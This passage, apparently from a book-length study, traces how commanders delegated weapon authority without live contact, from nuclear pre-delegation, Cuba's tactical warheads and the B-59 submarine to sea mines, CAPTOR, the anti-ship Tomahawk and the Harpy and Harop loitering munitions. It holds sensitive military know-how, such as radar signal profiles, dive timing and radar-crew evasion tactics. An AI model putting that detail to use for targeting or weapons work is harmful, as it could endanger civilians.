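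Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty: stopping a single deranged person, satisfying the legal requirements for American control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle, and making a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorized use. Making a stolen weapon useless would require further development, perhaps including a mechanism to destroy the weapon if anyone tampered with the lock.

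Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electro-mechanical lock. Some older bombs would get a simple combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. For these bombs and for short-range weapons, crews would keep the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents.

With a lock on the weapon, the president depends on the restraint of whoever holds the code, rather than of everybody who can reach the weapon. How much the lock restricts use therefore depends on the rules about who gets the code. Wiesner pointed out that the code could be held at any level of command, down to the American custodial officer standing next to the weapon, in which case the weapon would be as ready to use as before.

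If a distant headquarters holds the code to a lock, a commander who loses contact with it is left with a weapon that does not work, whereas under Eisenhower's instructions, losing contact with the president gave the commander authority to use nuclear weapons. The headquarters can avoid this by sending the code out early in a crisis, but that is pre-delegation again, and it is hard to undo once contact is lost.

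Wiesner estimated that installing permissive action links across NATO would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, a defense secretary discovered that many tactical weapons still had no links, and finishing the installation took another two years. Strategic forces based in the United States also had to wait. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for those land-based missiles until a feasibility study was ready, and bombers and strategic missiles got coded controls only in the mid-1970s. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that for years the unlock code at the silos was eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the code was a clear example of Feaver's paradox of control.

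The Navy resisted permissive action links longer than the other services. Its missile submarines had none at sea, and relied instead on several keys and the participation of much of the crew. The Navy's reasons were that an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine, no foreign troops had custody of the weapons, and a submerged boat might be unable to receive a code. As a result, the forces most likely to lose contact with their commanders also had the fewest physical limits on what they could do while out of contact.

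Some safety devices do not depend on a communications link. Feaver describes environmental sensors that keep a warhead from exploding unless it has gone through the exact sequence of spin, acceleration and change of altitude that an intended launch or drop would produce. If a crew accidentally drops the warhead on a runway, nobody has to send it a message to prevent an explosion.

### Soviet tactical weapons in Cuba

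The Soviet Union had the same problem in 1962, when it secretly sent nuclear weapons to Cuba. The medium-range missiles apparently needed codes from Moscow to launch. But the Soviet force also had 98 short-range warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. According to the National Security Archive (2013), local commanders were certainly able to fire these without codes. American intelligence never learned that the short-range warheads were there.

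Historians and Soviet veterans disagree about whether the Soviet commanders in Cuba had advance permission to use tactical nuclear weapons. On September 8, 1962, the Defense Ministry in Moscow prepared an order authorizing General Issa Pliyev, who led the Soviet forces in Cuba, to decide whether to use these weapons if the Americans attacked and he could not contact Moscow. Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same instructions orally before leaving for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans agreed. Some historians hold that because Malinovsky did not sign the order, Pliyev never had this authority.

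On October 22, when Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without using the missile forces or any of the nuclear warheads. Five days later, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, categorically confirmed that Pliyev must not use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow, and asked him to confirm receipt.

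The National Security Archive takes the telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, reasoning that Moscow would hardly have sent it unless it feared that commanders thought they could fire. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the telegram "confirms" a prohibition. That wording would also fit if Pliyev had never had permission and Moscow was only making sure.

Either way, the withdrawal of authority depended on a working link and on Pliyev's obedience. If American bombing had cut his communications before October 27, he would have had to weigh the October 22 order, which excluded the nuclear warheads, against anything he had heard in Moscow before leaving for Cuba.

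### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, had left for Cuba on October 1. On October 27, American ships and aircraft hunted one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The hunt continued until the submarine's batteries were nearly empty and it had to come up. Accounts of what happened next differ on some important points.

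The best-known version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-interception team. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes B-59 as still submerged, with temperatures between 45 and 50°C in most compartments, carbon dioxide near a deadly level, and men fainting. In Orlov's account, after hours of explosions, Captain Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted that war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the political officer Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

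In his own 1997 account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. He said an American plane flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and opened fire. The captain could have ordered an emergency dive, Arkhipov said, and once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or past it. When the men could see again, they realized it was firing past them. The account doesn't mention the nuclear torpedo or anything Arkhipov did to prevent its use.

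Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in 2012. Like Arkhipov, he said the incident took place on the conning tower, but he said that Savitsky had ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. According to Ketov, Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

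The National Security Archive (2022) compared these accounts and pointed out that Ketov, Orlov and two other officers who support the story did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he was hostile to the press coverage and avoided the main question. Savitsky therefore probably called for the nuclear torpedo, but it is uncertain whether the submarine was submerged at the time and how far the preparations went. In 2002 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The officers' accounts are more complicated. In Orlov's version, Savitsky controlled his own anger and consulted two officers, and in Ketov's, a blocked stairway caused part of the delay.

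Arkhipov also quoted the captain's standing orders, which allowed him to use conventional weapons if the Navy's commander-in-chief ordered it or the submarine came under armed attack. The crew had unreliable contact with Moscow and followed the crisis mainly through snatches of American public radio. Nobody had given Savitsky a criterion for deciding whether cannon fire past the hull was an attack or a warning. Telling the difference took at least one officer who could see the searchlights and had a moment to think.

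### British letters and Soviet command rockets

Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter of instructions to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, in case an attack destroys the government. The crew keeps the letter in a safe, and the commander is to open it only after concluding that this has happened and that nobody with authority remains. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

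The British government acknowledges that these letters of last resort exist but keeps their contents secret. Accounts by former officials and the historian Peter Hennessy list the likely choices as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, or joining an allied navy. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said he would have retaliated if necessary. According to a popular story, one test of whether Britain survives is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, but the official procedure is not public.

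Eisenhower's instructions set out when commanders could decide to use nuclear weapons, whereas a British letter of last resort can contain the decision itself. That decision may be not to fire, but an enemy cannot safely count on this without having read the letter. British submarines do not need a code from shore to launch, so whether the letter is followed depends entirely on the crew's willingness to wait for the right conditions and then obey it.

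The Soviet system, called Perimeter, relied much more on machinery. Its best-established component is a command rocket, which carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts launch orders to other missiles as it flies over them. Soviet engineers tested these rockets from 1979, and the system entered service in 1985. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

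Public knowledge of the rules for using the Soviet Perimeter system comes mostly from people who worked on it, especially the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich. In his account, the leadership had to activate the system during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the General Staff had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets. Yarynich said that designers had considered a fully automatic version but that the Soviet Union never adopted it. Public evidence does not support the popular belief in a "Dead Hand" that would destroy the United States with no human involvement. How the system works today is unknown outside Russia.

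If Yarynich was right, even the Soviet Union, which automated most of its retaliation, left the final step to a few officers. American leaders also kept people in that role. Feaver told the Senate that it had been technically possible to remove them for decades, but that every generation of strategic leaders had considered doing so extremely foolhardy.

### What carries over to conventional weapons

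The nuclear documents are useful to someone drafting an order for a loitering munition, mainly because many careful people worked on them and still made mistakes. They limited the triggers and targets, and made the authority lapse when contact returned, but they left the assumption about China unchanged for years. A munition's time window is far shorter, so world politics will rarely change within it. But a staff that reuses last month's engagement box and target profile could easily make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

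The duty to try the link first also applies to a munition. A commander could require it to check for a cancellation just before it attacks, and it would sometimes receive one despite the jamming. But a failed attempt would mean much less than it did in 1959, when the Atlantic commander was to treat total silence as a sign that Washington was under attack. Silence is expected when a munition is sent into jamming, so it is no evidence of whether the commander still wants the radar destroyed.

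Among the physical limits, the environmental sensor is a better model than the coded lock, because a weapon built to work without a link could not receive a code at the moment of attack. A fuze that arms only inside the engagement box and before 04:00 needs no message. These limits would hold even if the targeting software failed, provided the fuze had its own clock and reliable position data.

Secrecy is useful here too, since an enemy who knew the permitted area and hours of attack could switch off the radars or put out decoys. But the Furtherance orders are a reason to show these limits to people outside the chain of command, such as military lawyers and testers with the right clearances.

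Cold War delegation differs from authorizing a munition in advance because the recipients were human. Eisenhower wanted the deputy defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. No equivalent meeting is possible with a munition, which can follow only the letter of its instructions. A munition also cannot doubt that the condition for an attack has really been met, the way somebody on the submarine B-59 apparently did.

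The other great difference is the scale of harm, which partly favors the munition. Nuclear planners feared a failure to fire almost as much as a mistaken launch, because deterrence depended on the response. If a loitering munition wrongly holds its fire, the commander usually loses one munition and perhaps the chance to hit one radar, so a commander can lean much further toward "never" than Eisenhower could. The danger is that smaller stakes also make the authorization easier to give. No American president ever had to find out how well the nuclear instructions worked, but an army might issue orders like the invented one every night, and even a low error rate would then kill people regularly.

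## Sea mines and the anti-ship Tomahawk

Governments tried to limit unattended weapons decades before the first electronic computer. In 1907, delegates at a peace conference in The Hague agreed on rules for automatic contact mines, which float in the water and explode when any hull strikes them, whether it belongs to a warship or a fishing boat. The crew that laid a mine cannot stop it from exploding.

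### The Hague rules of 1907

The convention's preamble, in the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, gives the reasons for the rules. The delegates regarded sea routes as "the common highways of all nations" and wanted peaceful ships to be able to use them even in wartime. They also thought it impossible to ban the mines outright, so they settled for restrictions on how navies built and used them:

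- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

A time limit on a drifting mine also limits how far it can travel while armed. In a steady current of 2 knots, a mine drifts 2 nautical miles in an hour but 48 in a day, and by then the crew that laid it has little idea where it is. An anchored mine stays where the crew put it as long as its cable holds, so the delegates required it to become harmless when the cable broke rather than after a set time.

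The rules for mines that stayed on their moorings were much weaker. Governments promised only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to warn shipowners about the danger zone, but could wait until military needs allowed it. After the war, each country was to remove its own mines and tell its former enemy the location of any it had anchored off the enemy's coast.

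The convention also set a crude limit on targets by forbidding navies to lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports for the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping. A navy could get around this limit by naming a second purpose, and no mechanism in the mine enforced it.

Countries whose mines did not yet meet the design rules only had to convert them as soon as possible. The convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it, and according to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

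### An expiry date with a failure rate

The 1907 rules did not specify how reliably a mine had to become harmless. Negotiators set numerical standards for this in 1996, when they revised an international agreement on land mines. By then, more than 110 million land mines lay hidden in 68 countries, according to an estimate in *Army of None* (2018), Scharre's history of autonomous weapons.

The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets its strictest expiry rules for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which an army scatters by artillery, rocket or aircraft to injure people. Designers must ensure that at least 90% of activated mines destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

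Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines. After 30 days, up to 1,000 may remain, and all of them may still be live. After 120 days, up to 10 may still work, so the backup can fail in only 1% of the 1,000 leftover mines if none of them destroys itself late. The other 990 no longer function as mines but still contain explosive, and a farmer who finds a leftover mine cannot tell whether it is one of the 10 that still work.

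The backup can be as simple as the protocol's example, a battery that the mine needs to work. The battery runs down even if the self-destruct timer fails, and the mine then stops working without a further command. A loitering munition has a similar backup because it eventually runs out of fuel, although it then comes down somewhere with its warhead. An order that requires a munition to destroy itself at 04:00 should therefore also state how often the mechanism may fail and what happens to the munition when it does.

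Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same two limits unless they are inside a marked and fenced area that troops monitor. The army must clear such an area before abandoning it. If an enemy attack forces the troops out, however, the protocol does not require them to monitor or clear the area for as long as they are unable to, which leaves the mines with no guards and no timer.

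The protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no maximum failure rate for them. It does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea. Many countries went further in the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines but permits antitank and naval mines.

### CAPTOR: a torpedo that waited for submarines

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), fielded in 1979, had a much narrower target class than a contact mine. Aircraft, ships or submarines could lay it in deep water, where it anchored to the seabed and listened with sonar. As Work describes it, the mine ignored surface ships. If it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo that homed in on the submarine, with no further human involvement. One of its purposes was to keep Soviet submarines out of the waters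 between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

CAPTOR stayed in one place, but its torpedo had a published range of 8,000 yards (7.3 kilometers). One mine could therefore threaten a circle of about 168 square kilometers, more than a quarter of the invented order's engagement box.

Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low for three reasons: the mine's deep-water surroundings contained no civilian objects, the mine responded only to a particular type of acoustic signature, and friendly and allied submarines would know where the minefields were and stay away. These reasons are persuasive for the Cold War North Atlantic, but only the second depends on the mine itself. The third depends on secret charts reaching every friendly submarine, and would not have protected a neutral country's submarine whose crew had no chart.

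Work also does not cite a time limit among his reasons. Scharre points out that mines can lie in wait for years, sometimes long after a war has ended, unless their designers make them deactivate themselves. With CAPTOR, a long wait would have added little danger to civilians, because merchant ships stayed on the surface. The main danger would have been to submarines that had a right to be there after the fighting stopped.

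### How the anti-ship Tomahawk found a ship

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had to find its target on the surface, among everyone else's ships. The US Navy put it on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, although nobody recognized this at the time. An attack would have gone roughly as follows:

1. A satellite, patrol aircraft or radio direction-finding station detected an enemy ship beyond the horizon. Computers combined such reports and used the ship's estimated course and speed to work out where it had gone since.
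2. The launching crew received this estimate and planned the flight. A control system selected a search pattern and calculated the probability of success.
3. The missile flew toward the estimated position using inertial navigation, which tracks movement from an onboard record of acceleration and turns. The crew could not send it an update.
4. Near that position, the missile searched with its radar. If it found nothing, it flew the search pattern to cover the area the ship could have reached.
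5. The missile attacked a ship it found with a 1,000-pound warhead.

Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog history based largely on a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman, describes a receiver that helped the missile choose between ships by detecting radar signals characteristic of the intended target. The receiver could help only if the target was transmitting. Some reports suggest that the Navy had set it to detect a radar on one class of Soviet helicopter carrier, which had only two ships.

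The Navy had doubts about step 1 from early on. It set up trials called Outlaw Shark to test whether position reports from many sources were good enough to aim a missile over hundreds of miles. Hatch, Luber and Walker recount in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* that simulated launches in the Mediterranean showed such targeting was feasible. All three worked at the laboratory, which helped design the trials, and Luber was its project engineer for Tomahawk.

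Congress's auditors were less impressed. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) cites a Navy evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978, which found that the Navy's ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited. It was especially weak at identifying ships. The auditors also criticized the Navy for testing the targeting system in a structured environment without specific criteria for success, and recommended more realistic trials. The two accounts are compatible, since a system can reliably send a missile to the right part of the sea without identifying which ship there is the enemy's.

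### How far the target could have gone

When the missile arrived, the ship could be anywhere it could have reached since the last report. If it could sail at speed *v* in any direction for time *t*, its possible positions filled a circle with radius *vt* and area π(*vt*)².

If a position report is 30 minutes old at launch, a ship that can do 30 knots may already be 15 nautical miles from the reported position. The missile flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, or nearly 500 knots, so a flight of 250 nautical miles took about another 30 minutes. By then, the ship could be 30 nautical miles from the reported position, and the area it could be in is four times as large as at launch.

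The danger to other ships depends on how many there are. Suppose merchant ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square nautical miles. Suppose also that the missile cannot tell ships apart, attacks the first one it finds, and is equally likely to find any ship in the circle first. If the circle contains *m* merchant ships on average, the missile's chance of attacking the right ship is (1 − e^(−*m*))/*m*.

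| Time since the report | Radius of the circle | Area | Average number of merchant ships | Chance of attacking the right ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (at launch) | 15 nautical miles | 707 square nautical miles (2,400 km²) | 0.7 | 72% |
| 60 minutes (on arrival) | 30 nautical miles | 2,827 square nautical miles (9,700 km²) | 2.8 | 33% |

The traffic density is invented, and real planners could do better. A ship usually keeps to a rough course, so they could concentrate the search where the ship was most likely to be, and the radar receiver would sometimes help the missile pick the right ship. But the original report could be wrong by several miles, and delays were often longer than 30 minutes. Naval Gazing puts the usual delay in the finished system at under an hour, down from several hours in the early 1970s. The search also used a lot of fuel, so a missile that could fly 450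 nautical miles had an effective range of only about 250.

In a 1980s simulation, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy's goal was for 90% to hit the intended ship, but only 12% did. These figures are secondhand and come without the scenario, so the 8 hits on neutral ships don't establish a general error rate. With more merchant traffic, more missiles would probably have hit neutral ships.

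### A weapon that officers did not want to fire

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1980s, told Scharre it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". McGrath explained that officers weren't confident they knew how the situation around the target would change while the missile was in flight. Unless a helicopter or another sensor stayed on the target throughout, the area of uncertainty kept growing. Scharre writes that the risk of hitting a merchant ship might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but that a crew was unlikely to get approval to fire in anything less.

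McGrath's other reason was that the missile might find nothing and be wasted. "Because the weapons cost money," he said, "and I don't have a lot of them." GAO had put the program cost at about $4.4 million per missile, five times that of the shorter-range Harpoon. This is one officer's recollection, but it fits the simulation, in which more than 40 percent of the missiles apparently hit nothing.

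The Navy retired the anti-ship version in 1994 without having fired it in combat. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the reason was that the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away. The end of the Cold War was probably the deciding factor, since it removed the prospect of the one war in which commanders might have accepted the risk to merchant ships. The Navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land, where an old position report does much less harm because buildings do not move.

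### What else is inside the area

Deveraux uses both CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk as precedents for autonomous weapons because people made careful decisions before activating each one. They chose the area and the target class, and for the Tomahawk they also calculated the probability of success. Work called CAPTOR's risk extremely low, but officers were reluctant to fire the Tomahawk at all. This was mostly because planners could be fairly sure that a large object moving deep underwater was a submarine, but could not know which merchant ships would be near an enemy cruiser an hour later.

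A limit on area is therefore only as good as the commander's knowledge of what else is inside it. Unlike the Tomahawk's search area, the rectangle in the invented order does not grow during the flight, but the commander's knowledge of what is inside goes out of date just as quickly. A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour can travel the length of the rectangle's shorter side in 20 minutes.

One remedy is to authorize an attack on a single ship instead of a class of ships. A promotional animation for the American LRASM anti-ship missile shows a sailor choosing an enemy cruiser that a satellite has found. After the missile loses communications, it detects five objects, narrows them to three and picks the one that matches the cruiser. The missile still has to search a growing area. A merchant ship in that area should not match the cruiser, but the manufacturer's animation is not evidence of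 how often this method would work.

McGrath wanted a data link more than autonomy, so that crews could send the missile updates about its target. The Navy has since moved in that direction. According to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, the Navy began planning a new anti-ship capability in 2017 for the Block IV Tomahawk, which already had a two-way satellite link. If jamming cuts that link in flight, the circle of the target's possible positions starts growing again from the last update.

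## The Harpy, a munition that hunts radars without an operator

An air-defense radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, but some missiles can home in on its transmissions. Crews therefore transmit as little as they can. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) describes one of their oldest tricks, which is to switch the radar on for perhaps only a few seconds, then off before an aircraft carrying such a missile can locate it.

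Switching off the radar works partly because the attacking aircraft cannot stay. A homing missile flies for only a few minutes, but an expendable munition can circle for hours, so a crew that has survived one attack still cannot safely switch its radar back on. The crew may lose the radar if it transmits, but it cannot guide its own missiles while the radar is off.

Israel built the Harpy to force that choice on air-defense crews. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the idea grew out of the 1982 war in Lebanon, where Israel had great success using radar-homing missiles and unmanned decoys together against air defenses. *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, credits the original concept to the United States and Germany, which both abandoned it early on. SIPRI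 describes American, German and British projects in the early 1990s, all later cancelled. Cost, technical trouble and controversy over letting a machine choose targets contributed to the cancellations, which left Israel with most of the export market.

### One mission, from loading to impact

Nearly everything the public knows about how the Harpy works comes from its manufacturer, the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). IAI calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). The fullest account of a mission is The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which a journalist wrote with IAI's help. Both describe how the weapon should work, without giving results from independent tests.

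Before launch, the ground crew loads the area where the munition will circle and a database of signals from known air-defense systems. SIPRI adds that the munition may carry rules for choosing between targets. The crew does not have to enter the location of any radar, which IAI advertises as a strength on its web page.

The crew fires the munition from a canister on a truck, well behind the front. A rocket launches it, its wings unfold, and a piston engine takes over. Ynetnews gives the average speed of the newer Harpy NG as 120 kilometers per hour, so it would need about an hour and 40 minutes to reach an area 200 kilometers away. It navigates by satellite or along a programmed route. Palladyne AI, an American company, claims on its sales page, *HARPY*, that the weapon also works where the enemy is jamming satellite navigation.

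On arrival, the Harpy turns on its seeker, which detects radar signals without emitting any. Several Harpys can share an area without overlapping, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*.

IAI does not publish its matching method, but receivers of this kind generally measure a signal's frequency, the length of each pulse, the gap between pulses and how often the beam sweeps past. A target profile sets a permitted range for each measurement. Suppose a profile requires a frequency between 3,000 and 3,100 megahertz and a sweep every 6 seconds. A merchant ship's radar can transmit at 3,050 megahertz, but its antenna typically turns once every 2 or 3 seconds, so it would match the profile's frequency but not its sweep interval. Engineers can narrow the ranges to exclude more civilian radars, but the munition will then miss more military ones, because their crews can change their settings.

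When a signal matches, the munition dives on its source without anyone approving the attack. IAI emphasizes that the Harpy can attack vertically, because most air-defense systems have a blind spot directly overhead.

If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, the Harpy aborts its attack. It then resumes circling, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), an inventory of 24 such weapons. The enemy crew can therefore stop the attack at any moment by switching off the radar, but the commander who launched a fully autonomous Harpy cannot call it off.

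This feature also limits what the weapon can destroy. The Aviationist lists the Harpy's ceiling as 15,000 feet (about 4,570 meters) and its top speed as 225 knots. At that speed, a vertical dive from the ceiling takes about 40 seconds. A real dive may be faster or start lower, but a crew that transmits for five seconds at a time could easily stop before impact. The Harpy may therefore be more effective at deterring disciplined crews from using their radars than at destroying the radars.

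For many commanders, it is enough that the radars stay switched off. IAI sells the Harpy for "suppression" as well as destruction, and promises a safe corridor through enemy airspace. In the invented order, the commander wants bombers to pass at 03:30. If the munition circled from 02:00 to 04:00, kept every radar in the box switched off and then destroyed itself, it would achieve the order's purpose without attacking anything.

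Planning also has to cover a flight that finds no target. Most loitering munitions cannot land, and SIPRI reports that they destroy themselves if they find no relevant target. According to Ynetnews, the Harpy NG can instead go on to a secondary target or crash in a predetermined area. Someone has to choose that area as carefully as the engagement box, since an armed aircraft will come down in it. A secondary target also widens the authorization, because the commander has approved a second attack in case the first proves impossible. The munition has fuel for about nine hours, so it could still be flying long after the invented order's time window closes.

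### Why a radar makes a good target class

The political scientists Bode and Watts are critics of autonomous targeting, but in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) they accept that some objects suit it better than others. They distinguish objects that are military by nature, such as an armored fighting vehicle, from those that become military through their use or location, such as a bridge. A sensor may reasonably classify the vehicle as military because civilians are unlikely to be driving it, but the same reasoning does not apply to a bridge or a person.

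A missile battery's radar belongs with the armored vehicle, and in some ways it is a better case. Nobody runs a missile-guidance radar for civilian purposes. A tank in a camera image may be an abandoned wreck, but a radar that is transmitting is in working order. The munition also aborts its dive if the signal stops, so there is fresh evidence of what the target is until seconds before impact, which is true of few other targets.

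The strength of the evidence depends on what else in the box is transmitting. Airports, weather services and ships all use radar, sometimes on frequencies close to military ones. Suppose the box contains 2 air-defense radars and 20 civilian radars, and a profile matches 95% of air-defense radars and 1% of civilian ones. If all of them transmit during the two hours, there will be on average 1.9 correct matches and 0.2 wrong ones, so about 90% of matches will be correct.

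But air-defense crews turn their radars off to survive, while civilian radars keep transmitting. If each air-defense radar has only a 10% chance of transmitting during the window, the expected number of correct matches falls to 0.19, while the expected number of wrong ones stays at 0.2. Slightly more than half of the expected matches are now wrong, although the profile is as accurate as before. These numbers are invented, and planners can do a lot to reduce the problem. They can draw an exclusion zone around a fixed radar, such as an airport's, as the hypothetical commander did. Radars that move, such as those on boats, are harder to exclude.

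A radar's profile also doesn't identify its owner. Russia and Ukraine both operate the S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defense system, so a profile for one of its radars could match both friendly and enemy equipment in their war. A commander could keep friendly radars out of the box or order them to stay silent, but a radar that friendly troops captured at 02:30 and switched on to test would still match the profile.

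A decoy may make the attacker waste a munition and, worse, let whoever places it determine where the warhead lands. That person could put it on the roof of an apartment building, or leave it near a road without thinking about who drives past.

Even a real enemy radar sends out the same signal in an empty field as it does among refugees or beside a hospital. Bode and Watts quote the war studies scholar Jack McDonald, who argues that an opponent facing autonomous weapons benefits most from "clutter" that gets in their way. For a radar crew, the nearest clutter is usually a town. If McDonald is right, a weapon that works best in empty country gives radar crews a reason to move into towns.

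The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets. A radar's signal identifies the radar very well, but a commander needs another source of information about what else is within reach of the blast.

### What an operator adds, and what the link costs

IAI also makes a version with an operator. The Harop has nearly the same airframe as the current Harpy but carries day and infrared cameras in place of the radar receiver. A smaller weapon, the Mini Harpy, carries both. IAI's material and The Aviationist's account give this comparison:

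| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Radar receiver | Cameras | Radar receiver and cameras |
| Possible targets | Radars while they transmit | Vehicles, command posts, air defenses and other visible objects | Both kinds |
| Who selects the target | The munition | An operator watching video | An operator or the munition |
| Endurance | About 9 hours | 9 hours | 1 hour to at least 80 minutes |

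Like the Harpy, the Harop flies to its area alone, but an operator then directs it, studies the video, selects a target and starts the attack. If a bus drives up beside the target, the operator can call off the attack and reuse the munition. A second Harop can film the result. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) presents this "man-in-the-loop attack" as a way to avoid collateral damage.

The camera also serves a purely military purpose because it lets the operator attack a radar that has stopped transmitting, which the Harpy cannot do. IAI designed the Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. According to Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, a promotional article, the Mini Harpy's radar receiver can point the camera at the source of a signal. Once the camera has the radar in view, the operator can attack it even if it switches off. The article also notes the weakness of using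 a camera alone, which it compares to looking for targets "through a straw".

Staying in contact with a munition takes an operator's attention. An operator in charge of several Harops searches with one and occasionally checks on the others as they circle. Ynetnews reports that crews can launch 12 Harpys together, and all 12 can search at once because nobody has to watch their video.

Staying in contact also limits the Harop's range and depends on its height. The Aviationist puts the range of its data link at about 200 kilometers. By the rule for radio line of sight, a ground antenna 10 meters high can reach an aircraft at that distance only if the aircraft stays above roughly 2,060 meters. A Harop diving vertically at 225 knots would pass below that height about 18 seconds before impact, and the operator would lose the picture when a last look was most useful. SIPRI reports that the operator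 can abort until a few seconds before impact. With the same antenna, contact would last until about 3 seconds before impact if the target were about 90 kilometers away. A taller mast, a relay aircraft or a satellite would extend that distance, and FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* mentions a satellite link. The Aviationist notes that IAI had to adjust the Harop's communications for use at sea because a ship moves and has no relays on land.

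IAI claims that the Harop "overcomes challenges in communication" because it is immune to the jamming of satellite navigation. That immunity would help the munition track its own position, but it would not protect the operator's video and commands, which travel by a different radio signal that an enemy can jam separately. If a Harop really needs an operator to select its target, it becomes useless when that link fails, so a commander who expects jamming would do better with a Harpy.

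Buyers of the Mini Harpy make this choice themselves. On its web page, IAI offers operation with a person in the loop or, "as an option", fully autonomous operation. The Aviationist reports that an operator can stop an attack at any stage in either mode, so the autonomous mode is supervised while the link works. Neither the web page nor IAI's brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), specifies what happens to an attack already under way when the link fails, which is the most important detail about the weapon for anyone drafting an order for use under jamming.

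Even the Harpy may sometimes remain under human control after launch. Bode and Watts report that IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely, and SIPRI lists an operator-controlled mode for the Harpy NG. But *ISRAEL at Aero India 2017* (2017), an export catalog from the Israeli defense ministry's SIBAT, presents the Harpy NG only as a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon. Customers may well have received different versions.

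### Who bought them, and which one fought

Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as foreign users of the Harpy. They list Azerbaijan, India, Morocco, Turkey and an unnamed Asian country for the Harop. India and Turkey use both, which is one reason reports confuse the two weapons.

The Harpy is easy to confuse with the Harop. Some people call the Harop the "Harpy 2", and the two share launch canisters and control stations. The Harpy NG adopted the Harop's shape, so even a clear photograph may not be enough to tell them apart. Specialist sources also disagree about what each weapon can do. Airforce Technology says the Harop has a radar-homing mode, and SIPRI thinks it can attack air defenses in full autonomy, but IAI's current brochure lists only cameras. StrategyPage says the Harpy has a video camera that an operator can use.

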